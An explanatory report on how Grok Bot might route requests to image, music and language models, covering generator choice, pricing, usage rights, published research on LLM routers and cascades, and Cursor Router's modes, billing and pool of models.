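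SpaceXSI offers this arrangement to developers. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) records that in early August the company documented a built-in tool that lets Grok generate and edit images during a conversation. The language model helps because people's requests are often poor prompts. "Make a cover for this" is unusable for a generator without access to the conversation, but a language model can turn it into a description of the subject, background and lighting.

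A picture request involves choosing both a model to write the prompt and a generator to draw the picture. For example, Opus 5.5 could write a prompt for Midjourney, and either one could cause a disappointing picture. A request may also use more than one generator. SpaceXSI says that when a developer asks its video model for a clip from a text description, the system first makes a still image and then animates it.

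A model that outputs only text can still produce some visuals by writing code, which ordinary software can turn into a bar chart, a simple logo or an animation. When 新智元 had Grok Bot make a 30-second advert for itself, the article credited the video to Opus 5.5, a language model. It didn't explain how the Bot made the video, but code is a plausible explanation. Code won't produce a convincing photograph of a steaming kettle, though, so a person or a program has to decide whether a picture needs a generator.

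"Audio" is also too broad a category. SpaceXSI sells text-to-speech, so it could supply a video's narration itself, but it would need an outside supplier for music.

### A cover image and a soundtrack

Suppose the owner of a company that sells travel kettles sends a Bot a 40-second product video and a photo of the kettle, and asks for a cover image and an instrumental soundtrack. The table separates what the manuals describe from what Grok Bot would do if it followed the usual design.

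| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The owner attaches the video and the photo | Documented for Grok Bot |
| Cursor's servers choose a language model | Documented for Grok Bot |
| The language model examines the material and plans the work | Usual design |
| It writes a prompt, and software sends the prompt to an image generator | Usual design; SpaceXSI documents it for developers |
| It looks at the picture and asks for corrections | Usual design |
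| It writes a description of the music, and software sends that to Suno | Usual design; Musk named Suno, but the manuals don't describe this step |
| The Bot adds the music to the video on its cloud computer | The computer is documented, but not this use of it |
| The Bot returns the files as cards in the chat | Documented for Grok Bot |

A desktop message can include up to 20 attachments, with limits of 1 GB per video and 25 MB per image, according to Cursor. The owner should say what each file is for. If the Bot uses a photo of the company's kettle only as background information, the generator may produce an image of a kettle the company doesn't sell. Sending the photo itself to the generator for editing is safer.

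The picture is easier to check than the music. If Grok 4.7 were running this job, it could detect a misspelt product name on the cover and request a correction, because it accepts images. It doesn't accept audio, so other software could measure the track's length, but the owner would have to listen to judge whether the music suited the video.

At the end, the owner can preview each file, save it or reply with feedback. Cursor recommends asking for a revision of the existing file instead of a new copy. This matters more for generated pictures than for documents, because a fresh prompt can change the whole picture when the owner only wanted a different background.

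The chat also shows the Bot's tool activity, so the owner might see that the Bot called an image tool but not which company's model the tool used.

### Whether either service is live

As of early December 2026, no official page or published test appears to confirm that Grok Bot uses Midjourney or Suno as a back end. Neither appears in xAI's November FAQ or, as of 3 November, in SpaceXSI's news list. SpaceXSI's developer notes up to 13 November do not mention them either, but this is weaker evidence because those notes mostly cover the company's own models.

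xAI's guide to connected apps also doesn't mention Midjourney or Suno, though it explains how more than a dozen services, from Gmail to Shop Pay, work with Grok Bot. The app catalogue may well include services that the guide leaves out. But a connected app uses the customer's own account, whereas Musk was talking about services that SpaceX would supply.

新智元 claimed in October that Midjourney and Suno were already connected to Grok Bot, but its only routing test concerned the language model, and the article didn't show a Midjourney picture or a Suno song.

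A better test would be to ask for a song. SpaceXSI has no music model, so a finished track with convincing vocals would suggest that Grok Bot had access to an outside music service. The tester would need an account with no saved Suno login and would have to watch the Bot's screen to make sure it hadn't opened a music website. Even then, the service might not be Suno. Pictures are harder to trace because SpaceXSI can make them itself. Asking the Bot which generator it used isn't much help if the language model is only repeating text about Musk's announcement.

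Musk also raised hopes about Midjourney earlier, in February 2024, when he said that X was in "some interesting discussions with Midjourney", according to Tom's Guide's *Midjourney could be coming to Grok soon*. That December, xAI released its own image model, code-named Aurora. This one episode is weak evidence, but it is a reason to wait for a working product before counting Midjourney as part of Grok Bot.

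### Imagine Image 2.0 as the in-house choice

SpaceXSI announced its current image model, Imagine Image 2.0, on 7 August 2026. It added the model to its developer documents on 11 August, the day Grok Bot launched, according to Tech Dev Notes.

SpaceXSI hasn't published a rule for when Grok Bot should use Imagine and when it should use Midjourney. xAI's promise of the best outcome could cover pictures, but people disagree more about which picture is best than about whether a spreadsheet is correct.

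It isn't certain that Grok Bot uses Imagine, though Imagine is the likely candidate because SpaceXSI already owns it. SpaceXSI documents image and video generation with Imagine in the Grok chat app, which is a separate product. 新智元 wrote that Grok Bot's built-in image generation was quite good, but didn't name the generator. It also wrote that the Bot couldn't yet call another model, GPT-Image-2.5, directly.

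Imagine would suit the kettle cover for practical reasons as well. Its editing function accepts up to five source images, so it could use both a photo of the real kettle and the company's logo. It also offers two very wide formats, 21:9 and 5:2, and SpaceXSI recommends 5:2 for banners.

The case for Midjourney depends more on style. Version 8.2, released in August, improved creativity, image quality and personalization, according to AlternativeTo's *Midjourney v8.2 boosts image creativity, personalization and project organization* (2026). But personalization depends on a user's profile. If Grok Bot used a SpaceX account, the kettle company's Midjourney profile probably wouldn't affect the picture unless SpaceX had built a way to pass it along.

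Any comparison between the two should also account for Imagine's quality setting. The default for developers was medium until 28 August, when SpaceXSI changed it to "auto", which currently means low quality for new images and medium for edits. This is a very simple form of routing, based on the type of job rather than its estimated difficulty. Developers can override the default, but the Grok Bot manuals don't describe a way for users to do so. Someone comparing a Grok Bot picture with one from Midjourney might therefore be looking at Imagine's low setting without knowing it.

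Each response from SpaceXSI's API also shows developers the exact cost, which is based on the quality SpaceXSI actually supplied. The company therefore has a precise price for each Imagine picture, but Grok Bot's usage page doesn't show it.

### Interfaces and prices

Imagine has a public programming interface, with prices starting at $0.02 per image, according to SpaceXSI's *Get started with SpaceX Super Intelligence*. Midjourney's consumer plans are harder to compare because they sell time on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run the model. Tools.us.org's *Midjourney Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives* lists these allowances, based on Midjourney's documentation as of 23 October:

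| Plan | Monthly price | Fast GPU time | Price per fast minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 | 3.3 hours | about 5 cents |
| Standard | $30 | 15 hours | about 3.3 cents |
| Pro | $60 | 30 hours | about 3.3 cents |

The last column is the monthly price divided by the number of minutes. A one-minute job on the Basic plan would use about 5 cents' worth of the allowance, however many pictures it produced. Standard also includes unlimited image generation in a slower "relaxed" mode, so subscribers can make extra pictures at no additional charge if they wait longer.

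Suno sells subscriptions too. Its free tier limits the length and number of songs, while paid plans allow longer songs with better sound, according to the University of California, San Francisco. A subscriber's price per song depends on how many songs they make.

Musk's phrase "other leading APIs", which Constantin quoted, implies that SpaceX expects to use Midjourney and Suno through APIs. These could be open to any developer or privately arranged. Neither Musk nor SpaceXSI has disclosed which kind SpaceX would use or what it would pay.

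xAI doesn't give Grok Bot users a price per image or song either. Its assurance that using Opus 5.5 won't change the user's cost is about tokens, and it doesn't explain how a picture or a song would count.

The generator may be a small part of the cost. If Opus 5.5 reads 10,000 tokens of background and writes a 300-token prompt, that call costs 4.6 cents at the list prices 新智元 gave, while the cheapest Imagine picture costs 2 cents. A job with many steps before and after the picture could cost far more, so switching generators to save a cent or two would make little difference.

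### Rights in the output

The kettle company wants to use the picture and music in an advert, so it needs permission for commercial use. That permission depends heavily on whose account was used to generate the files.

The owner could subscribe to Suno directly and let the Bot operate the website. SpaceXAI's launch material describes Bots signing in to sites without a convenient programming interface, and a user can also add a custom connector if a suitable one exists. The owner's subscription terms would then apply. UCSF lists commercial usage rights as a feature of Suno's paid plans, so a free account would be a poor choice for an advert. The owner should also check whether Suno allows a program to operate the account, and the site may block the Bot even if it does.

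If Grok Bot instead used Suno through SpaceX's account, SpaceX would be Suno's customer. The owner's rights to a song would depend on what Suno allows SpaceX to pass on and what the Grok Bot terms grant. The owner's own paid Suno subscription wouldn't necessarily cover the song.

| Question | Owner's own account | SpaceX's account behind Grok Bot |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company use a Suno song commercially? | Yes, with a paid plan that includes the right | Undisclosed |
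| Can it keep a Midjourney picture private? | Yes, with Stealth Mode on the Pro or Mega plan | Undisclosed |
| What does each picture or song cost? | Depends on the subscription and how much the owner uses it | Undisclosed |
| Does the owner know which service made it? | Yes | Grok Bot doesn't show the model |

Midjourney's cheaper plans don't include Stealth Mode, the setting for private work. That could be a serious problem for a company whose new kettle isn't on sale yet. The owner would also need to check Midjourney's current terms of service for its rules on commercial use, because a plan's price and GPU hours don't determine them.

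The owner can't look up the right terms of use without knowing which company's generator made the picture, and xAI's FAQ has no entry on commercial use of generated images or music.

Permission to use a song is also different from owning its copyright. In the United States, copyright requires a human author, so a company might be allowed to use a generated tune in its advert but be unable to stop a competitor from copying the tune, unless a person contributed enough of the creative work.

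For an advert that will run widely, it is safer to make the soundtrack directly in a paid Suno account, save a copy of the terms, and attach the finished track to a message to Grok Bot. The Bot accepts audio files of up to 250 MB and can still do the editing.

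## How a router can tell an easy request from a hard one

SpaceXSI hasn't published how Grok Bot separates easy requests from hard ones. The main evidence that it will try to is Musk's follow-up post, in which he promised small models for simple questions. Researchers and other developers have published many methods, but there is no evidence that Grok Bot uses any of them. Most of these methods predict, from the request alone, whether a cheap model can handle it. Others have a model answer first and then judge the answer.

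### Fixed rules

A programmer can write routing rules by hand. One rule might send messages of under 50 words to a small model, and another might send anything with a spreadsheet attached to a large one. These rules need almost no computing, and a person can find and change a rule that picks the wrong model. But the rules can use only what software can easily detect, such as length, file type or certain words, and these are poor guides to difficulty.

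Developers of coding agents often write rules that choose a model by the type of step instead. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of such agents' source code, found that developers used several models mainly to save money. One agent, Prometheus, uses an advanced model to analyse the problem, edit the code and choose between possible fixes, and a cheaper one to retrieve files and verify results. Another, Cline, has a planning mode and an acting mode, and each can have its own model.

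This kind of rule works without judging the request. It relies on the fact that finding a file is usually easier than fixing what is in it. That is wrong for some jobs, such as correcting a one-letter typo in a huge program, where the error is hard to find but easy to fix.

### Predicting success from the request

A classifier is a small model that sorts things into categories, in this case requests the cheap model can handle and those it can't. To train one, developers run the cheap model on thousands of past requests and record which answers were right. The classifier learns which kinds of request the cheap model tends to get wrong. For each new request, it estimates the probability that the cheap model will succeed, and the router uses the large model if that probability is below a threshold. Developers can lower the threshold to save money or raise it to improve accuracy, without retraining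 anything.

An influential early version differs slightly in what it predicts. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, trained routers to choose between GPT-4, then a leading model, and the much cheaper Mixtral 8x7B. Their main data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. From about 65,000 of these votes, the routers learned to estimate the probability that a strong model's answer would win. The rule is

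use the strong model if P(strong model wins | request) ≥ α,

where α is the threshold. A higher α sends fewer requests to GPT-4.

Votes are plentiful and cover the open-ended requests that people make, but they don't measure whether the weak model's answer was good enough. A voter may prefer the strong model's thank-you note even though the weak model's would have done fine. A router trained on such votes learns to send requests for thank-you notes to the strong model, which adds unnecessary expense.

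A router costs very little to run. The most expensive of the four that Ong and colleagues built added no more than 0.4 percent to the cost of generating answers with GPT-4.

### Trying the cheap model first

A cascade calls a cheap model first, checks its answer, and calls a more expensive model only if the answer looks unreliable. Recognising a bad answer is often easier than predicting one.

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) introduced the best-known cascade for commercial language models. In its main example, the system classifies news headlines about gold by whether they report the price going up, going down, staying level or none of these. The cheapest model, GPT-J, answers first. A small scoring model then uses the headline and the answer to produce a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be right. If the score is above 0.96, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise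 it sends the headline to a second model, J1-L, and accepts that answer if it scores above 0.37. If neither answer is accepted, the headline goes to GPT-4.

The system learned the order of the models and both thresholds from labelled examples. It cost 80 percent less than using GPT-4 for every headline and was 1.5 percent more accurate. It could beat GPT-4 because the cheap models were sometimes right when GPT-4 was wrong, as GPT-J was on about 6 percent of headlines.

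People more often quote another figure from the same work, a saving of up to 98 percent while matching the best single model. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that the two figures are compatible because they come from different settings of the balance between cost and accuracy. But both come from favourable tasks. A scoring model can learn to sort headlines into four categories from thousands of examples with known answers, whereas a request to "reply to Dana about the delay" has no single right answer to learn from.

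Later cascades use checks that need less training data. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) describes one cascade where the cheap model verifies its own answer and another where the system collects several answers and escalates if they disagree. Agreement is a useful signal, but a model can repeat the same mistake across answers, and each extra answer costs money.

For agents, a developer can use cruder signs of trouble. *BudgetMLAgent* (2024) switches to a more expensive model for a step if the cheap one keeps replying in the wrong format or has chosen the same action several times in a row. These rules catch a model that is stuck, but not one that is confidently doing the wrong thing.

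### What one question costs

Suppose the cheap model costs *s* per question, the large one costs *l*, and the large one handles a share *p* of the questions. A router that decides in advance pays for one model each time, so its average cost is

(1 − *p*)*s* + *pl*.

A cascade pays for the cheap model every time and the large one on top of that when it escalates, so its average cost is

*s* + *pl*,

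plus the cost of checking the answers. At the same *p*, the cascade costs *ps* more, which is what it spends on cheap answers that it throws away.

Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 can illustrate this, though nobody has confirmed that Grok Bot divides questions between them this way. Cursor's official price for Grok 4.7 is $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20. At these prices, a question with 2,000 input tokens and a 500-token answer costs $0.007 on Grok 4.7 and $0.018 on Opus 5.5, assuming that both models count tokens the same way and write answers of the same length.

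| Approach | Cost per question | With *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 for everything | *s* | $0.0070 |
| Router | (1 − *p*)*s* + *pl* | $0.0103 |
| Cascade, before checking costs | *s* + *pl* | $0.0124 |
| Opus 5.5 for everything | *l* | $0.0180 |

The router saves 43 percent compared with using Opus 5.5 for everything, and the cascade saves 31 percent. These figures assume the same *p* for both, but the cascade may need a lower one because it sees the cheap model's answer before deciding whether to escalate. If it escalates only 18 percent of questions instead of 30, it costs about the same as the router.

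A cascade can also lose money. It saves something only if *s* + *pl* is less than *l*, which means that

*p* < 1 − *s*/*l*.

At these prices, going straight to Opus 5.5 is cheaper if the cheap model fails more than 61 percent of the time.

The checker has to be cheap as well. If Opus 5.5 checked each response by reading the question and Grok's answer, 2,500 tokens in all, the check alone would cost $0.010 per question. That would bring the cascade to $0.0224 per question, more than the cost of using Opus 5.5 to answer every question. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using a scoring model far smaller than any of the models it judged.

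The large savings in the early studies depended on large price gaps between models. GPT-4's input price was 150 times GPT-J's, so trying GPT-J first was almost free. In this example, Grok 4.7 costs 39 percent as much as Opus 5.5, so even a system that never used Opus 5.5 could save only 61 percent. To approach savings of 98 percent, SpaceXSI would need a much cheaper small model.

### Beating random assignment

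Splitting requests between a cheap model and a large one costs less than using the large one alone and usually gives better answers than using the cheap one alone, even if the split is random. To show that a router can recognise difficulty, its developers therefore have to compare it with random assignment at the same cost.

If the cheap model is right 70 percent of the time and the large one 90 percent, sending a random 30 percent of questions to the large model gives an accuracy of

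0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 90% = 76%.

A perfect router that could send the same 30 percent of questions to the large model would score 90 percent, provided that the large model also solves everything the cheap one does. Only 20 percent of the questions would need the large model, since neither model can solve the last 10 percent. A real router that scored 83 percent would be halfway between random and perfect routing.

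A router's maximum accuracy is higher if the models make different mistakes. If their errors were independent, both would fail on only 3 percent of questions (0.3 × 0.1), and a perfect router could reach 97 percent, above the large model's 90 percent.

The comparison with random assignment has to match cost, not just the share of questions sent to the large model. In the cost example, the cascade costs $0.0124 per question when it escalates 30 percent of them. For the same money, random assignment could send 49 percent of questions to the large model and get almost 80 percent right. The cascade has to beat that figure, rather than the 76 percent it would need to beat if only the share were matched. Any checking costs raise the target further.

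Ong and colleagues compared their routers with random assignment by measuring what share of requests had to go to GPT-4 to recover half the difference in quality between the two models. On MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions, their best router sent 13.4 percent, compared with 49 percent for random assignment. At those rates, both reached 95 percent of GPT-4's score. A company could therefore advertise "95 percent of GPT-4's quality with half the calls" for a router that assigned requests at random.

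The same routers did much worse on unfamiliar material. On a set of grade-school maths problems, all four routers trained only on Chatbot Arena votes were worse than chance. They needed to send between 54 and 59 percent of the calls to GPT-4, while random assignment needed 50 percent. After Ong and colleagues added training examples that GPT-4 had judged, the best router needed only 34 percent. On a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, adding about 1,500 similar questions cut the figure to about 35 percent for the three best routers, although those questions made up less than 2 percent of the training data. Routers seem to work best when they have trained on requests like the ones they will receive, so good results on exam questions are weak evidence of how well a router will handle requests to sort someone's email.

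### How well recent routers do

Random assignment is easy to beat if one model in the pool is much better than the rest. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also compared routers with the best single model used for everything. In one part of the study, which covered 13 leading models and ten sets of test questions, GPT-5 was the most accurate single model. The best routing methods improved on its accuracy by up to 4 percent, or matched it at up to 31.7 percent lower cost.

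Several methods, including FrugalGPT, struggled to save money without losing accuracy. OpenRouter's commercial router scored 24.7 percent below GPT-5, although it chose from a different pool of models.

The other part of the study used 20 small models of similar size, so the routers were looking for the right specialist instead of trying to save money. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) collects the average scores:

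| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice of model | 48.79% |
| Best single model | 68.01% |
| Best router | 71.94% |
| Best model for each set of questions, chosen in hindsight | 73.10% |
| Perfect choice for every question | 91.64% |

The fourth row shows that using one model for each set of questions, such as a maths contest or a coding test, would have beaten every router if someone had known in advance which model to choose. Li and colleagues suggest that much of what routers learn is how to recognise a question's subject. This helps them choose between a maths specialist and a coding specialist, but it doesn't help them identify the hard questions within a subject.

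Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *The Routing Plateau*, which tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. On average, only 0.22 percentage points separated the top five methods. A nearest-neighbour router, one of the simplest methods, was among the best. It finds similar questions in its training data and uses the model that did best on them. Yet the best routers were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect choice of model, depending on the benchmark.

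In Lu and colleagues' own benchmark, questions that at most three of the nine models could answer made up 14 percent of the total but accounted for 65 percent of the shortfall. The routers tended to send these questions to the strongest models overall, but the model that could answer was often a different one.

Comparing routers with a perfect choice of model can be unfair, because one of nine models may get a question right by luck, which no router could predict. Lu and colleagues tested for this by having the models answer each question ten times and counting a model as correct only if most of its answers were right. About 93 percent of the gap between the routers and the perfect choice remained, so luck explains little of it.

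Training eight routers more thoroughly, with thirteen times as much data (about 302,000 questions) and larger models for reading the questions, improved them by an average of only 1.24 points. The most likely explanation is that the text of a question often doesn't contain enough information to predict which model will fail. If so, SpaceXSI would gain little from a cleverer algorithm that still read only the user's message, and might do better to choose its pool of models carefully.

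### Short questions, long questions and the price of a mistake

A request's length is an unreliable sign of its difficulty, though software can measure it instantly. "Can our tenant sublet?" is four words long, but answering it may require a careful reading of the lease and the local law. A user might also paste in a long meeting transcript and ask for the date of the next meeting, which almost any model can find.

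Sending the transcript to the large model by mistake wastes more money than usual because the request is long. With 30,000 tokens of input and a 50-token answer, Opus 5.5 would cost about 12 cents and Grok 4.7 about 6. Such mistakes can also waste time. *Learning Agent Routing From Early Experience* (2026), which concerns the choice between a direct answer and a multi-step agent, describes a factual multiple-choice question that a language model answered correctly in 2.1 seconds. An agent searched and reasoned for 123.9 seconds to reach the same answer.

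Sending the tenancy question to a model that can't handle it is usually worse. The user gets a wrong answer, possibly a fluent one, and may act on it. How cautious a router should be depends on what a right answer is worth. If the large model has probability *r*ₗ of being right and the cheap one *r*ₛ, and a right answer is worth *v* dollars, the large model is the better choice when

(*r*ₗ − *r*ₛ) × *v* > *l* − *s*.

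In the cost example, Opus 5.5 costs 1.1 cents more than Grok 4.7. If a right answer is worth 10 cents, the router should use Opus 5.5 only when it raises the chance of success by more than 11 percentage points. If a right answer is worth $10, an improvement of about a tenth of a point is enough. So using a weaker model to save money rarely makes sense for a single question that matters to someone's business. Routing by cost is much more sensible for large numbers of trivial requests.

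The user and the company may disagree about *v*, because the user bears most of the cost of a bad answer.

### Difficulty that appears midway

For some requests, nobody can tell how hard the work is until an agent has opened the files. "Update the customer list" might mean correcting one phone number, or the agent might find that two databases have conflicting records for half the customers.

*SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) presents a router designed for this situation and tests it on coding agents, which face the same problem when a bug report could describe either a typo or a fault across several parts of a program. A cheap model starts the job and works for a few steps, up to four in the tests. A second, smaller model reads everything the cheap model has done and found, including error messages and the contents of files, and estimates how likely the cheap model is to succeed.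 If the estimate is high enough, the cheap model carries on. If not, a strong model starts again from the original request. It doesn't see the cheap model's notes, partly because they might lead it into the same mistakes.

If the early steps cost *e*, the average cost of a job is

(1 − *p*)*s* + *p*(*e* + *l*).

This formula reduces to an ordinary router's when *e* is zero, and to a cascade's when *e* equals *s*, because the cheap model then finishes the whole job before anyone checks it. The method is a compromise that provides some of a cascade's information at a fraction of the cost.

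In one test, Son and colleagues used DeepSeek V3.2 as the cheap model and Gemini 3 Pro as the strong one. On a standard set of 500 real software issues, DeepSeek solved 62.4 percent for $22.60, and Gemini solved 70.4 percent for $391.30. They scored each router on how many issues it solved across the range of budgets. A score of 1 meant matching Gemini's success rate at DeepSeek's cost. Their router scored 0.780 after two steps, compared with 0.627 for a version that read only the issue's description. It also did better than random assignment, which they simulated 400 times.

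The evidence is weaker than those scores suggest. The routers trained on 400 of the 500 issues and were tested on the other 100. If those resembled the rest, Gemini solved only about eight more of them than DeepSeek, so one or two issues could change a router's score considerably. The smaller model also predicted no better after two steps than from the description alone. It scored 0.605 after two steps and 0.620 from the description, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

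The advantage also disappeared on a second set of issues, from software projects that the routers hadn't seen in training. With GPT-5 mini as the cheap model, the routers that used the first few steps scored between 0.482 and 0.547, below the 0.626 of the version that read only the description. Son and colleagues attribute this to differences between the projects. They also prove that seeing the early steps can never make the best possible decision worse. But the proof doesn't count the cost of those steps, and it assumes an ideal decision-maker, while a real router has to learn from limited examples.

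Starting again is also easier for a coding agent than for one that does office work. The strong model can start from a clean copy of the code, but the cheap model may already have sent an email before the router switches a hard email task to the strong model.

The steps of a long job also affect one another. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) found that the best model for one role in an agent depends on which models fill the other roles. A planner that writes brief instructions might work well if a strong model carries them out, but badly if a weak one does. A router that chooses the best model for each call separately can therefore end up with a poor combination. AgentOpt instead tests combinations of models on complete jobs. This takes more work because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of roles. With three candidate models for each of four roles, there are 81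 combinations.

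## Cursor Router, the same company's documented router

Cursor Router picks the model for requests in Cursor's coding product, now called Grok Build. Cursor launched the router on 22 July 2026, about three weeks before Grok Bot. It is the documented system most similar to Grok Bot's routing, because Cursor's servers do the routing for both and Cursor has published a good deal about Cursor Router.

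As of early December, though, neither Cursor nor SpaceXSI appears to have said that Grok Bot uses Cursor Router. The closest evidence is the reply in *Query about Grok Bot Cursor Agent Usage and Model Selection*, which covers only the Cloud Agents that a Bot starts and doesn't mention the router. There are also reasons to doubt a link. Cursor trained the router on programming work, while Grok Bot mostly handles email, spreadsheets and errands. The router treats Grok as the default and outside models as the upgrade, whereas Lauren said in October that every Bot ran on Opus 5.5. Cursor might have retrained the same software with a different default.

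### The three modes

A developer selects Auto in the model picker and then chooses what to optimize for.

| Mode | Aim | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Keep token spending low | Individual plans from Premium ($30 a month) up, Teams, Enterprise |
| Balance | Strong results at a moderate cost | Teams, Enterprise |
| Intelligence | Results close to the best models' for less money | Teams, Enterprise |

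The Cost mode is the old Auto mode, renamed. According to Cursor, the router is on by default for Teams, but Enterprise administrators have to turn it on. Administrators can remove up to two of the modes, and can either make Auto the default for new chats or lock the picker so that developers can use only Auto.

In the forum thread *Auto router broken, ONLY ever picks Grok 4.5*, a staff member wrote that Auto chooses models based on internal benchmarks, quality scores and current load. If so, the same request could go to different models as load changes. A staff reply in *Which models are behind Cursor Auto mode?* gave the same factors but declined to publish a list of the models or the routing algorithm.

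Two Cursor employees, O'Keefe and Volkov, have since explained much more in *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*. It describes a system for the Balance and Intelligence modes that learns from developers' work instead of benchmark scores, and it doesn't mention load. The forum replies may describe the older logic, which Cost mode kept at launch, although the staff member used "Auto" and "Cursor Router" as names for the same thing.

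### How Balance and Intelligence choose

The router chooses a model at each turn of the conversation. A model called Compass predicts whether the developer will be satisfied with the response. O'Keefe and Volkov use this prediction as a stand-in for difficulty, since people rarely have to correct an agent after asking for something simple. If the predicted chance of satisfaction is high enough, the router sends the turn to Grok.

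Otherwise the router sorts the turn by the part of the program involved, the type of task, and features such as a visual change. It then looks up which models have done well on similar work. In Cursor's data, Grok was good value for routine jobs such as commands in Git, a system for tracking code changes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was strong at planning, Claude Opus at database queries, and Claude Fable, a more expensive Anthropic model, at debugging.

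An outside model qualifies for a type of work only if Cursor is roughly 75 percent confident that the model does better than the cheap default. The router then picks the combination of qualifying models with the largest expected improvement that keeps the average cost per turn within the mode's budget, which is bigger for Intelligence than for Balance. Because the limit applies to the average, the router can spend heavily on a difficult bug if enough other turns are cheap.

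Cursor trained Compass on what developers did next. Moving on to another task counted as success, and correcting the agent counted as failure. This method provides a huge amount of data from real work, but it also counts a success when a developer moves on without noticing a bug.

Compass separates easy turns from hard ones. The turns it rated most likely to succeed got a positive signal 96 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for those it rated least likely. But since most of the "hard" turns also went well, a better model could fix at most 29 percent of them.

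### Test results

Cursor tested the router on millions of live requests. At launch, it reported that Intelligence came close to Fable on user satisfaction at about 60 percent lower cost, and that Balance did better than Claude Opus 4.8 at about 36 percent lower cost. It also published the cost per commit, meaning per saved set of code changes:

| Model or mode | Cost per commit |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.69 |
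| Claude Opus 4.8 | $7.34 |
| Cursor Router, Intelligence | $6.76 |
| Cursor Router, Balance | $4.63 |

By this measure, Intelligence was 47 percent cheaper than Fable, a smaller saving than the headline figure. It was only 8 percent cheaper than Opus 4.8, so its advantage over that model was mainly in quality. Cursor put the difference in satisfaction at about 15 percent.

In August, O'Keefe and Volkov reported savings of 68 percent for Intelligence and 41 percent for Balance, against the same two models. Some of that improvement may have little to do with routing, because Cursor had added Claude Opus 5 to the pool since the launch. The router was therefore compared with Opus 4.8 while it had access to a newer model. A comparison with Opus 5 alone would have been more informative.

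The published figures also compare the router with single models, not with assigning requests to models at random for the same cost. They are good evidence that a mixture of models can be cheaper than using Fable for everything, but weaker evidence that Compass recognises difficulty well enough to justify the added complexity.

### The pool, and a company that forbids Grok

The router requires Grok 4.6 and turns off if an administrator blocks that model, according to the rules Cursor had published by 12 November. Cursor also recommends GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5. Blocking one of them makes routing worse, and blocking both disables the router. If an Enterprise customer blocks any other model, the router uses a permitted one where possible.

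Cursor says it requires Grok because the router needs a powerful but inexpensive model for turns that don't justify an upgrade. At launch, the required model was Grok 4.5.

A company that forbids Grok therefore can't use Balance or Intelligence, even if it allows every model from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its developers have to choose models by hand, and can still save money if they remember to switch to a small model for simple work. In *Which models are behind Cursor Auto mode?*, a developer whose employer hadn't approved Grok asked for a way to limit Auto to permitted models. A staff member called the request sensible but said Cursor didn't yet support it, and suggested avoiding Auto.

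A company on the Teams plan has a harder problem because the router is on by default and only Enterprise customers can block models, as a staff member confirmed in Cursor's launch thread. The company would have to rely on its developers to stay off Auto.

Turning Grok off in a developer's personal settings may not stop Cursor from using it. In *Grok re-enables itself after being disabled in Settings*, a user reported that Auto still used Grok after an update that was supposed to fix the problem. In *Cursor IDE force enabling Grok 4.5 and setting as default model*, another user reported that the editor switched from a manually selected model to Grok, which the user's organization hadn't approved. These are individual bug reports, so they don't show how common the problem was, but they give a compliance officer reason not to rely on that setting.

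The pool also depends on whether other companies are willing to supply models. If the November cutoff proposed in OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* had gone ahead, Opus 5 would have been the only recommended model left. Under the same rules, a customer that blocked Anthropic might then have lost the router. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that OpenAI has now made a new deal with SpaceX that keeps its models in Grok Build.

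### Billing by mode

According to Cursor's *Models & Pricing*, a request in Cost mode draws on the subscription's weekly usage pool, whichever model answers it. In Balance and Intelligence modes, requests that go to Grok use the weekly pool, while requests that go to an outside model use prepaid credit at that model's list price. For most outside models, Teams and Enterprise customers also pay the Cursor Token Rate, an extra $0.25 per million tokens.

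A request with 20,000 uncached input tokens and a 1,000-token answer costs 4.6 cents at Grok's standard prices. On an outside model priced like Opus 5.5, it costs 10 cents, plus a Token Rate surcharge of about half a cent. The surcharge also applies to cached tokens, raising their price from $0.20 to $0.45 per million for several outside models on Cursor's list.

Cursor's Cost mode launched with its own fixed token prices. On 24 August, Cursor changed its documentation to price all three modes at the list price of whichever model served the request, as Tech Dev Notes recorded. By November, Cost requests counted as use of Cursor's own models again.

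Balance and Intelligence also surprised some existing customers. In the launch thread, a longtime user wrote that Auto had always meant a cheap flat rate, but that the setting had moved to Balance and now charged top-model prices. According to Cursor's documentation at the time, Balance and Intelligence were on average about twice as expensive as Cost. The router could therefore save money for a company that had used Opus for everything but double the bill for one that had used the old Auto.

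### Whether to show the model's name

By default, Cursor hides which model answered a Balance or Intelligence request, so that people judge the result on its merits rather than by the model's name. A team administrator can choose to show the name at the start of each response.

Hiding the model's name helps a router that learns from its users. A developer who distrusts Grok might correct its work more readily than the same work from Claude. Cursor would then record a failure caused more by the name than by the code, and the router could wrongly learn to avoid Grok.

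But a customer who pays a different price for each model has good reason to want to know which one answered. Knowing the model also helps customers diagnose bad results and check compliance. In *Which models are behind Cursor Auto mode?*, one user guessed from a fast response that a complex task had gone to Composer 2.5. The staff member replied that speed didn't prove anything, promised to check the logs for that request, and asked for one or two more request IDs for a more precise review. Request IDs may be unavailable when Privacy Mode is on.

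The bill can show which model was used when the chat does not. The longtime user in the launch thread described an on-demand charge labelled with GPT-5.6 Sol and Auto Balanced. Checking is easier in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, because its automatic mode shows the model's name when the user hovers over a response, according to GitHub's *Copilot auto model selection is generally available in JetBrains IDEs* (2026). This is probably a better default for paying customers, because they can read the answer first and look up the model afterwards.

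### The complaint that Auto always picked Grok

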